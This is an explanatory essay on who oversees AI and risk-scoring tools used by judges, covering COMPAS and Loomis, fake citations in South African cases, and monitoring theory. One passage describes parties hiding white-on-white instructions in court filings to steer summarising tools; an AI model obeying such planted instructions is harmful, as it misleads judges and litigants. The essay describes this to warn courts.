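# Who checks the tools that assist judges: Quis custodiet ipsos custodes and machine learning in the courts

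## The question and the tools it is asked about

The Latin phrase *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes?* is usually translated as "Who will guard the guards themselves?". It comes from the sixth Satire of Juvenal, a Roman poet of the late first and early second centuries, and people now use it for the general problem of controlling those who hold power over others. In courts, the problem has recently come to involve software. Judges in many countries work with judicial support tools, meaning software that gives a judge, or someone who advises a judge, a score, summary, search result, warning or draft, while the judge still decides. The judge is supposed to check what the software produces, which raises the questions of how well judges do this and what anyone else could do if they do it badly.

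### Juvenal and Plato

Lines 347–348 of Juvenal's Satire VI are about adultery. Old friends advise a husband to lock his wife in, and the speaker replies that the guards are the weak point because a careful wife will start with them.

Juvenal may not have written "quis custodiet ipsos custodes". Modern editors tend to treat the passage as a later insertion. In 1899 an Oxford undergraduate, E. O. Winstedt, found 34 unknown lines of the satire in a manuscript from around 1100. They include a fuller version of the same passage, and scholars have argued about them ever since. Sosin (2000), in *Ausonius' Juvenal and the Winstedt Fragment*, makes a good case that the lines are at least ancient, because Ausonius, a poet of fourth-century Bordeaux, seems to echo them in a poem for his dead sister. Sosin concedes that this does not prove Juvenal wrote them.

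In the longer version, the guards keep quiet about the wife's affairs in return for sexual favours, and because they now share her guilt. This describes how checking fails more exactly than the slogan alone, since the guards are awake and competent but have acquired a reason not to report.

The phrase does not appear in Plato, though writers often credit it to him. The closest passage is in the *Republic*, at 403e, where Socrates says that the guardians of his ideal city must not get drunk, and Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. Plato assumed that the guardians' upbringing would make further guards unnecessary, which is one of several theories of how a chain of checkers can end. By 1861, when John Stuart Mill quoted the Latin in a book on representative government, the question was about the state rather than a wife.

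### Six kinds of tool

Researchers have studied risk scores more than any other judicial support tool. A risk score is a number or grade, computed from facts about a person, that estimates the chance of a later event such as reoffending or missing court. The best-known example is COMPAS, which belongs to the company Equivant. American courts use it to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend (Cofone, 2021, *AI in Judicial Decision-Making*).

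Other tools work with text. The *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), from the Council of Europe's commission for the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ), cover several of them. A search tool can suggest case law related to the claimant's complaint and the defendant's response. Transcription software can turn a recorded hearing into a written record, which CEPEJ puts in the first and least risky phase of adoption. Draft rulings come in the last phase, and only for highly standardised matters such as payment orders and small claims where all the evidence is on paper. Fortune (2024) reported that judges in Argentina were already using language models to summarise their decisions in plain language.

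The sixth kind of tool flags unusual sentences. It compares a judge's proposed sentence with past sentences in similar cases and raises an alert if they differ greatly, as some software in Chinese courts does. This reverses the direction of checking, because the tool is used to check the judge.

Tools that look simple can do as much damage as ones that look clever. A transcript that drops the word "not" from a witness's answer can be as harmful as a bad draft, and an appeal court may later rely on that transcript.

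### How a risk score goes wrong

Developers of a risk score use records of past defendants to find which facts correlated with the event the score is meant to predict. They give each fact a weight, then add up the weights that apply to each new person. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research, reports that most scores in use rely on traditional statistics of this kind and use little machine learning. The Public Safety Assessment, an American tool for decisions on release before trial, uses nine factors. Its developers apparently estimated the weights by regression and rounded them to whole numbers.

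A hypothetical tool gives 2 points for being under 23, 1 for a pending charge and 2 for an earlier missed hearing. A 21-year-old with a pending charge and one missed hearing gets 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. If 30 out of every 100 past defendants with 5 points failed to come to court, the tool reports a risk of 30%. Someone must then choose a cut-off. The judge sees "high risk" if the cut-off is 25%, but a milder label for the same defendant if it is 35%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold a normative matter. A lower threshold labels more harmless people as dangerous, while a higher one misses more people who will abscond or reoffend, and no amount of data can settle which error is worse.

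Several things can distort the result. The software uses only recorded facts, so it ignores a new job or a sick mother unless there is a field for it. It often predicts rearrest, which depends on where the police look as well as on who offends. Age correlates with race in American criminal data because black defendants there tend to be younger, so it is less neutral than it may seem. A tool that ignores sex can overstate women's risk.

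This is why the tools need validation, which means testing whether a tool predicts correctly for the people on whom courts use it. The share of correct predictions is a poor measure when reoffending is rare. If fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a tool that always answers "no" is right more than 95% of the time. Researchers therefore prefer AUC, the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a random person who reoffended than to a random person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than flipping a coin, and 1 means perfect ranking. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that found values between 0.64 and 0.73, which is clearly better than chance but far from perfect.

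AUC does not measure whether a tool's probabilities are accurate, however. If a programming error doubled every probability, so that 10% became 20% and 30% became 60%, the order of the defendants and the AUC would stay the same, but every probability the judge saw would be wrong. The tool would no longer be well calibrated. In a well-calibrated tool, about 30% of the people given a 30% risk do what the tool predicted. Very few validation studies report calibration, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, although a judge who takes "30%" at face value is relying on it.

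### How generated text goes wrong

A generative AI system, such as ChatGPT or Copilot, produces text in answer to a request. It uses a large language model, which has learned from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word or part of a word. The model computes how likely each possible continuation is, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), written for judges in England and Wales, points out that the most likely combination of words is not necessarily the most accurate.

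A hallucination is a false statement, quotation or citation that generative AI presents as real. Legal citations are prone to this error because their form is so regular that AI can easily produce two party names, a year, a volume and a court in the right order, whether or not the case exists. CEPEJ distinguishes output that contradicts the source text from output that adds false material, and considers hallucinations inevitable or at best reducible. It recommends that software automatically check every citation against official legal sources. This would catch an invented case, but not a summary that cites only real documents and reverses the meaning of one of them.

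A party can also cause errors on purpose by hiding instructions in a filing, for example in white letters on a white page. A summarising tool will process the instructions even though a human reader will not notice them. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary and CEPEJ both warn courts about this practice.

The two families of tool need different checkers. One person with a law library can expose an invented citation in a few minutes, in the case where it appears, but nobody can detect a miscalibrated score from a single case. If a defendant with a 30% risk of missing trial turns up, that doesn't show the score was wrong, because 70 out of 100 such defendants should turn up. Finding the fault requires comparing hundreds or thousands of scores with what happened afterwards, and an individual judge has neither the data nor the time to do that.

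### The chain of checkers

In an ordinary sentencing, a court might use both a risk score and a summary of the file. The first party able to check these tools is the developer, which can see everything about the software but knows nothing about the defendant and earns money from the sale. The buyer, usually a ministry or a court administration, can demand tests before it signs the contract. CEPEJ wants courts to keep the right to verify algorithms and training data and to be able to change supplier. A buyer that doesn't secure these terms at the start will find it hard to obtain them later.

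An adviser then uses the tool. This might be a probation officer, who enters the facts and puts the score in a report, or a clerk, who asks for a summary. The adviser is well placed to notice a wrong date of birth but not a wrong weight in the tool's model. Then the judge reads the material and decides. The opposing lawyer can challenge it, an appeal court can overturn the result, and a legislature or an inspectorate can change the rules or examine the tool across many cases.

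Most official reassurance rests on the judge reviewing a machine's output before it takes effect, an arrangement called human in the loop. Its known weakness is automation bias, the tendency to accept the output without enough checking. Cofone holds that decision-makers have a marked tendency to over-trust tools, and that the opposite error, ignoring a tool after seeing it fail, is the lesser danger. However, the systematic review that Cofone cites for automation bias comes from medicine. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that judges in real courts often override risk scores, and that the scores have changed pretrial and sentencing decisions modestly at most.

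So there is rather little evidence that judges obey risk scores. That finding does not extend to summaries and drafts, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left out of their review. A judge who receives a score still has the file, whereas a summary may be all the judge has. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary instructs judges always to read the underlying documents, but no outsider can tell whether they did.

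The chain has three other weaknesses. The first is that the judge cannot see how the tool works. Equivant has published little about how COMPAS works, and researchers have had to reconstruct its formula from the outside. CEPEJ would allow only models that reveal their internal decision-making, and it is hard to see which current language model would qualify.

A litigant may never learn that a judge used a tool. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary tells judges that they generally need not describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. Two months later, CEPEJ took the opposite view and gave the parties a right to know which elements of a ruling had AI assistance. CEPEJ's position is better for anyone who wants oversight to work, because a lawyer cannot challenge a summary without knowing it exists.

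Finally, an appeal court sees the record and the ruling, but usually not how the judge got from one to the other. If a summary left out a witness's retraction and the judge never noticed, the ruling will still read well. UNESCO has a further worry, that judges might start explaining why they departed from the machine instead of explaining their decisions. Satterthwaite (2025) relays this worry in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, a report to the UN General Assembly by the Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers. CEPEJ answers that no judge should have to justify departing from the machine. This protects judges from pressure, but it also removes a trace that an appeal court could have used.

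### Why courts are a special case

For a hospital or a bank, the natural remedy would be an outside inspector with the right to examine everything. Courts resist this with good reason, because it could threaten judicial independence, the rule that nobody outside the courts may direct or pressure a judge in deciding a case. International human rights law treats the right to an independent tribunal as absolute. A government official who could read a judge's requests to a chatbot would learn how the judge was leaning before the ruling came out. That would give serious power to a government that dislikes its judges.

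Judicial independence is also a reason to inspect the software, because outsiders can use it to influence judges. Satterthwaite writes that governments and private companies shape a tool when they design and train it, that judges may suffer reprisals for departing from its recommendations, and that administrators can use court software to impose efficiency targets. She concludes that judiciaries must govern their own use of AI. Few had begun to do so in 2023, when up to 44% of the judicial staff in a UNESCO survey had used AI for work but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines.

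A judiciary that oversees its own tools has a conflict of interest, because if it chose a tool, paid for it and praised it in public, it has some reason to avoid finding its faults. Auditing the tool separately from individual cases eases part of the difficulty. An auditor who tests a risk score on ten thousand closed files does not direct any judge's decision, and CEPEJ recommends independent technical audits as a safeguard of independence. This separation works less well for generative AI, where the record of requests and drafts is close to a record of the judge's thinking.

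Courts have settled this in very different ways, which can be compared by asking four questions. Who checks the tool? Can they see the code, the data, the results over many cases, or only a finished ruling? What can they do about a fault, from correcting a single case to withdrawing the software? And who checks them? In the ordinary sentencing above, the judge has ample power to act but can see very little of how the tool works, while the developer can see all of the software but has no duty to the defendant. An outside auditor could provide the information the judge lacks, if the court allows an audit.

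## How a chain of checkers can end

Suppose a country requires everyone who checks a judicial support tool, or who checks another checker, to be checked by someone not yet in the chain. A judge checks the tool's summary, an appeal court checks the judge, an inspectorate checks the appeal court, and so on. The chain must either go on for ever, which is impossible because no country has enough people, or stop at someone nobody checks, which breaks the requirement. If the country allows people already in the chain to serve as checkers again, the chain can also form a circle.

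In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) called the need for a guardian to watch each guardian an infinite regress and pointed out that the supply of guardians is finite. Giving each guardian several people to watch only delays the problem, because each guardian can watch only so many. For example, a judge with 1,000 summaries to check has no time to check a colleague's.

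The regress shows only that a finite chain of checkers without a circle has an unchecked end. The person at that end may still do the job well. The known answers differ on what could make that end safe.

### Rules that need no guard

Hurwicz said that enforcement succeeds when the outcomes of the "true game", his name for the game with forbidden moves included, make illegal moves less attractive than legal ones. Some economists hold that good rules enforce themselves through a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. Hurwicz denied that this is enough, because the usual argument considers only the moves that the rules allow, and real people can also break the rules.

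English judges are instructed always to read the documents behind a summary, and never to sign after reading the summary alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that skipping the documents saves two hours, and that once in 1,000 cases someone finds out and causes the judge 100 hours of trouble. That trouble averages six minutes per case, so a judge who cared only about time would skip the documents, even if every judge in the country agreed that the rule was sensible.

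Most judges care about other things, and Hurwicz relied partly on that. He called people "intervenors" if their ethics rule out corrupt behaviour and they have the power or standing to discourage it in others. He said well-functioning societies try to pick their judges from among them. His answer is close to Plato's, and he supported it only with what he called casual empiricism. It also fits software rather badly, because a conscientious judge will try to check a summary but can still miss the error through automation bias.

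Hurwicz also mentioned devices that need no human guard, such as the spikes in a car park that slash the tyres of anyone leaving by the wrong exit. A court could buy software that blocks the release of a draft ruling until the judge has opened every document the ruling cites. The software would record that the judge opened the documents, but could not detect whether the judge read them.

His other answer was the voters, who can remove a supervisor who tolerates corruption. They form the top of the chain because they have the power to act and a reason to. But voters can't see whether a judge read a file, and most countries deliberately keep judges independent of voters.

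### Guardians who check one another

In Federalist No. 51, a 1788 essay defending the proposed American constitution, James Madison wanted to give each branch of government the means and personal motives to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. This scheme needs no final guard, because rivals hold each other back. Hurwicz reduced the idea to a circle of three guards. Guard 1 watches the treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2.

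Such a circle is hard to arrange for a judge who uses a tool. The judge checks the tool and the appeal court checks the judge, but trial judges do not check appeal courts. Madison's scheme also needs rivalry, which is strong between opposing lawyers but may be weak between two judges in the same building. A ministry and a judiciary are often rivals, but judicial independence makes it hard for the ministry to check judges. Madison knew that courts were an exception, and observed that permanent tenure soon frees judges from any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them.

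The other weakness is collusion. In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, Strulovici (2021) assumed that guardians have no ethics and that any two neighbours in the chain can bargain away a punishment. Unless rewards or punishments have no upper limit, monitoring is then impossible, and his answer to who guards the guardians is "no one". The model would fit Juvenal's guards, who kept quiet because they shared the guilt, better than it fits courts, where most judges have some ethics and few are open to a bribe. But a milder form of collusion seems likely enough in courts, because an appeal judge who relies on the same summarising software every day has a reason to go easy on a colleague who trusted it.

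Hurwicz described a chain of corruption that did end. Members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Senior judicial officials outside the arrangement then set up a sting, made arrests and advanced their careers. They gained more from exposing the scheme than from joining it, so they did not need to be exceptionally virtuous. They also did not need a truthful report from inside the agency, because they created a situation in which they already knew what an honest official would do.

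### Testing the checker with planted faults

Rahman (2010) turned that trick into a general theory in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, and the *American Economic Review* published a later version of the paper in 2012. In his example, Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to count the till every night and report any mismatch with the bills. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he will report one without counting. A bonus for reporting no mismatch fails in the same way, and a flat wage gives him no reason to count.

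In Rahman's solution, Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob therefore has to count the till to know which answer will earn his wage. American airport security uses a similar method, putting images of bombs on baggage inspectors' screens. Some police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see who hands them in.

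The formal version gives the payments needed to get a monitor to look. Let μ be the share of occasions without a planted fault. The monitor earns 1/μ for a correct "all clear" and 1/(1−μ) for correctly reporting a fault, with the effort of looking set at 1. If 10% of occasions contain a planted fault, the payments are about 1.11 and 10. A monitor who never looks earns 1 on average, either by always answering "all clear" (0.9 × 1.11) or by always reporting a fault (0.1 × 10). A monitor who looks earns 2 on average, and the extra 1 just covers the effort. If only 1% of occasions contain a planted fault, the payment for finding it rises to 100.

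Courts could not pay judges this way, because a bonus for each error found would make a judge's income depend on whoever ran the tests. Judicial independence exists to prevent that kind of dependence. But a court can still use the planted faults, without the payments, to find out how good the checking is.

Rahman also had an answer to the regress. If a monitor's shortcut shows up in the results, the owner can make it unprofitable. If it could never show up, whatever anyone else did, the shortcut must detect faults as well as the full check does, so the owner has no reason to object. The monitor might then take a shortcut from that shortcut, but a monitor with a finite number of possible behaviours eventually runs out of new ones. Similarly, a litigant need not worry about a judge who skips half of every file but would catch exactly the same errors.

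Ann herself could still avoid paying Bob by falsely claiming to have taken money. Rahman's basic model rules this out by assuming that the owner's secret instructions are verifiable. A court could get the same protection by having an auditor deposit a sealed list of the planted errors before the test. The auditor is then one more checker, but anyone can check the auditor by opening the list.

An invented example shows what such a test could measure. A tool writes 1,000 summaries a year for a judge. An auditor takes summaries of closed cases, plants 50 known errors in them, mixes them with clean summaries and asks the judge to check the batch against the files. The judge catches 30 of the 50, an estimated catch rate of 60%. With only 50 errors, the 95% interval (the range of true catch rates that fit this result reasonably well) is wide, from roughly 46% to 72%. If the year's summaries contain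 30 real errors, a judge who catches 60% of them will miss about 12.

In practice nobody would know that there were 30 real errors, but the court could estimate the total from the errors the judge corrected. Suppose the judge corrected 18 errors in live cases that year. If those were 60% of the total, there were 18 ÷ 0.6 = 30 errors, and 12 got through. Using the whole interval, the number that got through could be between about 7 and 21. This estimate is rough, but without the test the court would know only about the 18 corrected errors, and might well take them as proof that the checking worked.

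The clean summaries matter too, because a judge who marked every summary as faulty would catch all 50 planted errors.

The planted errors must also resemble real ones. Suppose the judge notices 90% of wrong names but only 20% of omissions. If an auditor plants 40 wrong names and 10 omissions, the judge will catch 38 of the 50, or 76%. But if the tool's 30 real errors are 6 wrong names and 24 omissions, the judge will catch only about 10 of them, or 34%. An auditor should therefore draw the planted errors from a record of the tool's actual mistakes, in similar proportions, although that record will contain too few of the mistakes that people find hard to notice.

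The errors must also stay out of live cases. An auditor who puts a false sentence in a live file and fails to remove it in time has caused the harm that the test was meant to prevent. Anyone allowed to put false statements before a judge could also use them to steer rulings. When the test uses closed cases, the judge knows it is a test and probably reads more carefully than in ordinary work, so the measured 60% is best read as an upper estimate of the judge's usual performance.

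### Two checkers with the same blind spot

When one checker misses too much, the natural remedy is to add another. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If each misses a share m of the errors, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1−m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when one checker's miss reveals nothing about the other's, and 1 when they always miss the same errors. The m² is what both would miss by coincidence, and the remainder is the extra overlap that comes from sharing a weakness.

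Suppose each checker misses 20% of errors (m = 0.2). Out of 100 errors, the first checker lets 20 through. With ρ = 0, the second checker catches 16 of those and 4 remain. With ρ = 0.5, it catches 8 and 12 remain. With ρ = 1, it catches none, so the court gains nothing by paying for a second checker.

Checkers tend to miss the same errors when they rely on the same source. Two clerks who read a summary without the file will both miss a witness the summary left out, however careful they are. They need a copy of the file to catch the omission, and adding a third clerk who reads only the summary would not help.

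In the South African case *Mavundla v MEC*, for example, lawyers for Philani Mavundla, a mayor in KwaZulu-Natal, cited nine earlier cases when seeking leave to appeal against a ruling. Judge Elsje-Marié Bezuidenhout could not find *Pieterse v The Public Protector*, one of the nine, in the law reports or the online database. She asked two court researchers to look for the cases, and they found that only two of the nine existed, one of them under a wrong citation, according to Moonstone's *AI in legal research under scrutiny after fake case citations*.

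By then four lawyers could have stopped the citations. GroundUp's *Lawyers in deep trouble for using AI to draft court papers* reports that a clerk at the firm drafted the document, and that nobody responsible for supervising the clerk made what the judge called "the most basic check". The advocate who argued the case trusted the clerk. The opposing advocate looked for one or two of the cases, failed to find them and decided to wait for the hearing. Nobody in this long chain of checkers had looked up all nine citations before the judge did.

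After getting her answer from the law reports, Bezuidenhout tested ChatGPT's reliability by entering the reference to *Pieterse*. ChatGPT wrongly confirmed that the case existed and, when asked, that it dealt with the legal point for which Mavundla's lawyers had cited it. It also confirmed another case that the court could not find and supplied the name of its supposed judge, according to the technology news site ITWeb.

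Nobody established where the citations came from. The clerk denied using AI and said she had found them in law journals, which Bezuidenhout seriously doubted, according to Business Day's *Judge finds lawyers may have used AI to source bogus citations* (2025). If they came from a chatbot, asking a chatbot to confirm them was a check with ρ close to 1 for those errors. One experiment from January 2025 or earlier can't show how often this happens. A newer system that searches before answering might well have caught the fault by consulting the law reports, which is how the two researchers caught it.

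In July 2026 another South African court dealt with false citations, this time in a judge's own ruling. The case, *FJL v TGO*, was a dispute between divorced parents over private school fees. Wright (2026), writing for the majority of the High Court in Johannesburg, upheld the ruling and declined to discuss AI. Judge Ingrid Opperman agreed with the result but wrote separately about the citations. The acting judge who made the ruling, a practising lawyer sitting temporarily, had cited a non-existent case called *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA* in five paragraphs, attached quotations to the wrong cases, and credited some false references to an advocate who had never supplied them.

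Opperman did not find that the acting judge had used AI, although she thought it the most plausible explanation for *Lubbe*. She distinguished between AI as an assistant, which courts generally seem to accept if the judge verifies the output, and AI as a decision-maker or "verifier of last instance". The phrase is useful because it describes the software's position in the chain. A chatbot that flags doubtful citations does little harm if a person with access to the law reports checks after it, but as the last check it would have let *Pieterse* through.

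Opperman also wrote that verifiability is essential to law, since others must be able to find and check it. This nearly ends the regress for citations, because the chain stops at a published law report that anybody can open, rather than at another person with a career to protect. Summaries of evidence have a weaker end point, because usually only the judge and the parties can open the file.

### Patrols and alarms

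The false citations in *FJL v TGO* came to light because the father had lost. His lawyers went through the ruling and listed its errors shortly before the appeal. The other side agreed that the list was accurate, a librarian confirmed it, and Opperman had a court researcher check it again. This resembles what the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz called fire-alarm oversight, writing in 1984 about how the American Congress controls government agencies. Such oversight starts only when an affected person complains or appeals, whereas police-patrol oversight relies on inspectors who look for faults on their own initiative.

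McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress, which critics had accused of neglecting oversight, had sensibly chosen alarms over patrols. It had given citizens and interest groups the means to examine decisions, complain and seek a remedy. Alarms take less of the overseer's effort than patrols, which spend much of their time where nothing is wrong, and they direct attention to faults that have hurt someone.

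Courts already rely mainly on alarms, in the form of appeals. Appeals work well against invented citations, which a motivated opponent can look up. But the father in *FJL v TGO* was wealthy and had two advocates and an automatic right to an urgent appeal. A tenant who loses a small claim may have none of these. Opperman pointed out that a judge's citations escape the scrutiny an opponent would give to a lawyer's. If nobody appeals a ruling, a false citation may stay in it.

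The alarm also produced a limited response. The order stood because the majority thought it correct and Opperman, who redid the analysis with real cases, reached the same result. In practice, the easy way to deal with the acting judge is not to renew the appointment, but that leaves no public finding. Opperman decided to send her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates South African lawyers and keeps its power over an acting judge after the appointment ends.

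People can raise an alarm only if they know there may be something to complain about. In *Absa Bank v Masina*, a South African dispute of August 2026 over a repossessed car, the judge disclosed that ChatGPT had produced the reconciliation of the debtor's payments with the bank's ledger. She wrote that she had examined it and was satisfied it was accurate. The debtor can now compare it with his own records. Without the disclosure, he would have had no particular reason to suspect that a machine had done the arithmetic. Arthur Goldstuck, a technology analyst quoted by ITWeb, wants judges to go further and keep the material they submitted, the output, the name of the model and a record of their checks.

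Patrols can find faults that nobody has complained about, but they take more work when faults are rare. In the invented example, 12 errors passed in 1,000 summaries. If an inspector rereads 100 of those summaries at random and spots every error in them, she should expect to find about one error, and there is more than a one in four chance that she finds none. Planting errors is a kind of patrol that takes less work, because the auditor doesn't have to wait for the tool to fail.

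Inspecting risk scores without waiting for a complaint may be the only way to check them. Miscalibration does not show in a single case, so neither the defendant nor the appeal court has anything to report. A Dutch inspectorate eventually carried out such an inspection of a score used in probation reports.

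## COMPAS and State v. Loomis: a secret score at sentencing

A defendant who doubts a risk score can appeal, as with any other part of a sentence. Eric Loomis did, which led to *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), probably the best-known ruling on risk scores. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using COMPAS at sentencing, although neither they nor the defendant could see how the software calculated its scores.

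### The scores and the sentence

Prosecutors in La Crosse County believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. They charged him with five offences, including recklessly endangering safety and possessing a gun despite an earlier felony conviction. Loomis said he had driven the car only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two of the lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and using a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three, but under the plea agreement the judge could still weigh them at sentencing.

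The judge ordered a pre-sentence report, in which corrections staff describe the offender to the court. The report included a COMPAS assessment based on Loomis's criminal file and an interview. COMPAS rates people from 1 to 10 on three risks (reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending), and Loomis scored high on all three. The report also warned that risk scores were not meant to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison.

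The prosecutor asked the judge to use the COMPAS scores in setting the sentence anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, and the risk assessment. The two consecutive sentences totaled six years in prison and five years under supervision, against a maximum of seventeen and a half years.

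Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the score had violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. He said he had a right to accurate information but could not test the accuracy of a secret formula. He also argued that the score described a group when he was entitled to an individual sentence, and that it took his sex into account. An expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

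Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS and later took the name equivant, treated the formula as a trade secret and would not disclose how it calculated the scores or how it weighted each factor. The Wisconsin Supreme Court said that Loomis could still check the information used in the calculation. His report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including twelve earlier arrests, and he could dispute any of them.

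That is a real but limited safeguard against clerical mistakes. If Loomis had shown that the police had arrested him ten times and not twelve, he could not have worked out whether the correction lowered his score. He also could not object to the weight that the formula gave to arrests.

The parties also disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor. The state believed that it calculated the score the same way for everyone and then compared men with men and women with women. Neither side could prove its version. The justices upheld the use of sex because they thought it made the scores more accurate. They may have been right, since men reoffend more often than women on average, but they did not find out how COMPAS used sex before approving it.

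Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and had got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court had refused it over her dissent, without giving a reason. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. Northpointe had an interest in the outcome, but the majority relied on the company's user guide anyway.

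### Consider, but do not rely

The court held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the determining factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to insist that judges may consider a score but not rely on it.

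This rule is very hard to enforce, because a judge who relied heavily on the score can give an appeal court the same independent reasons as a judge who ignored it. At a later hearing, Loomis's judge said that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this. He may well have been right, because Loomis had a dozen arrests and a poor record on supervision, and so was not a strong candidate for probation. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. But the judge made his statement after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and nobody could check it.

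The court also required written warnings in every pre-sentence report that contains a COMPAS assessment. They inform the judge that:

- the developer has used trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the scores classify too many minority offenders as high risk;
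- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change;
- the developer intended COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

Most of these warnings seem to be of little use to a judge. If the report gives a defendant 8 out of 10, they don't help the judge decide whether the right figure is 5, 7 or 9, because they mention possible errors without giving their size or, mostly, their direction. The same text accompanies every report, so it can't help a judge tell an accurate score from an inaccurate one. A cautious judge might ignore the score altogether, but then there was little point in including it.

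The justices wrote that they were in no position to judge the scientific reliability of the studies they cited, even though they had written briefs, oral argument and three months to consider the question. The warnings leave the same question to trial judges with full caseloads. Abrahamson wanted trial judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. That would give an appeal court more to read, but trial judges would still be discussing the tool without seeing its formula.

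The warning about validation is more useful because a state can act on it. New York had tested COMPAS on its own population and found its accuracy satisfactory. In California, a 2007 report for the prison service found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 study there found that the general score met the conventional standard of accuracy but the violence score did not. Wisconsin had chosen COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012 and still had not completed its own study in 2016. The court did not order a study or set a date after which judges would have to stop using the score.

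### ProPublica's test in Florida

Seven weeks before the ruling, the non-profit news organisation ProPublica published an outside test of COMPAS in a news story, *Machine Bias*. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. ProPublica chose Broward County, Florida, because the county used COMPAS in decisions on release before trial and because the state has strong open-records laws.

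The journalists used those laws to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and matched them with criminal records by name and date of birth. They calculated the error rates from 7,214 people they believed they could follow for two years. They treated any score of 5 or more as "higher risk" and any new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor local offences.

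All of this required only the scores and the later arrests, not the formula. ProPublica found that COMPAS ranked a random pair of defendants correctly about 64% of the time, or 66% on the full ten-point scale. This is typical of the figures Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite for such tools.

The controversy was about race. The table gives ProPublica's counts for black and white defendants and the resulting rates. The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest whom COMPAS had rated higher risk. The false negative rate is the share of rearrested people whom it had rated lower risk. The predictive value is the share of people rated higher risk whom the police arrested again.

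| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Lower risk, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Lower risk, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate (all rearrested) | 1,901 ÷ 3,696 = 51% | 966 ÷ 2,454 = 39% |
| False positive rate | 805 ÷ 1,795 = 45% | 349 ÷ 1,488 = 23% |
| False negative rate | 532 ÷ 1,901 = 28% | 461 ÷ 966 = 48% |
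| Predictive value | 1,369 ÷ 2,174 = 63% | 505 ÷ 854 = 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been rated higher risk, and among defendants who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely to have been rated lower risk.

The developer, equivant, "unequivocally" rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. Its defence was that a higher-risk rating meant roughly the same thing whoever received it. Among defendants with that rating, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again (last row of the table). If anything, the rating slightly understated the risk for black defendants. Other researchers confirmed that COMPAS was about equally well calibrated for the two groups.

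### Why both could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these findings do not contradict each other. Let p be the base rate, PPV the predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. Then, for any group and any cut-off,

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

The equation can be derived by counting defendants. Out of 100 defendants, 100p reoffend, and the tool correctly rates 100p × (1−FNR) of them as higher risk. For each correct higher-risk rating, there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong higher-risk ratings by the 100 × (1−p) defendants who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

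A hypothetical tool could treat the two groups more evenly than COMPAS did. Its higher-risk rating is right 60% of the time in both groups, and it misses 40% of reoffenders in both. The groups differ only in their reoffending rates, which are 51% and 39%, as in Broward County. The false positive rate is (0.51/0.49) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6 = 42% in the first group and (0.39/0.61) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6 = 26% in the second. To lower the 42% to 26% without missing more reoffenders, a developer would need a rating that was right 71% of the time for the first group. The same rating would then indicate a different likelihood of reoffending in each group.

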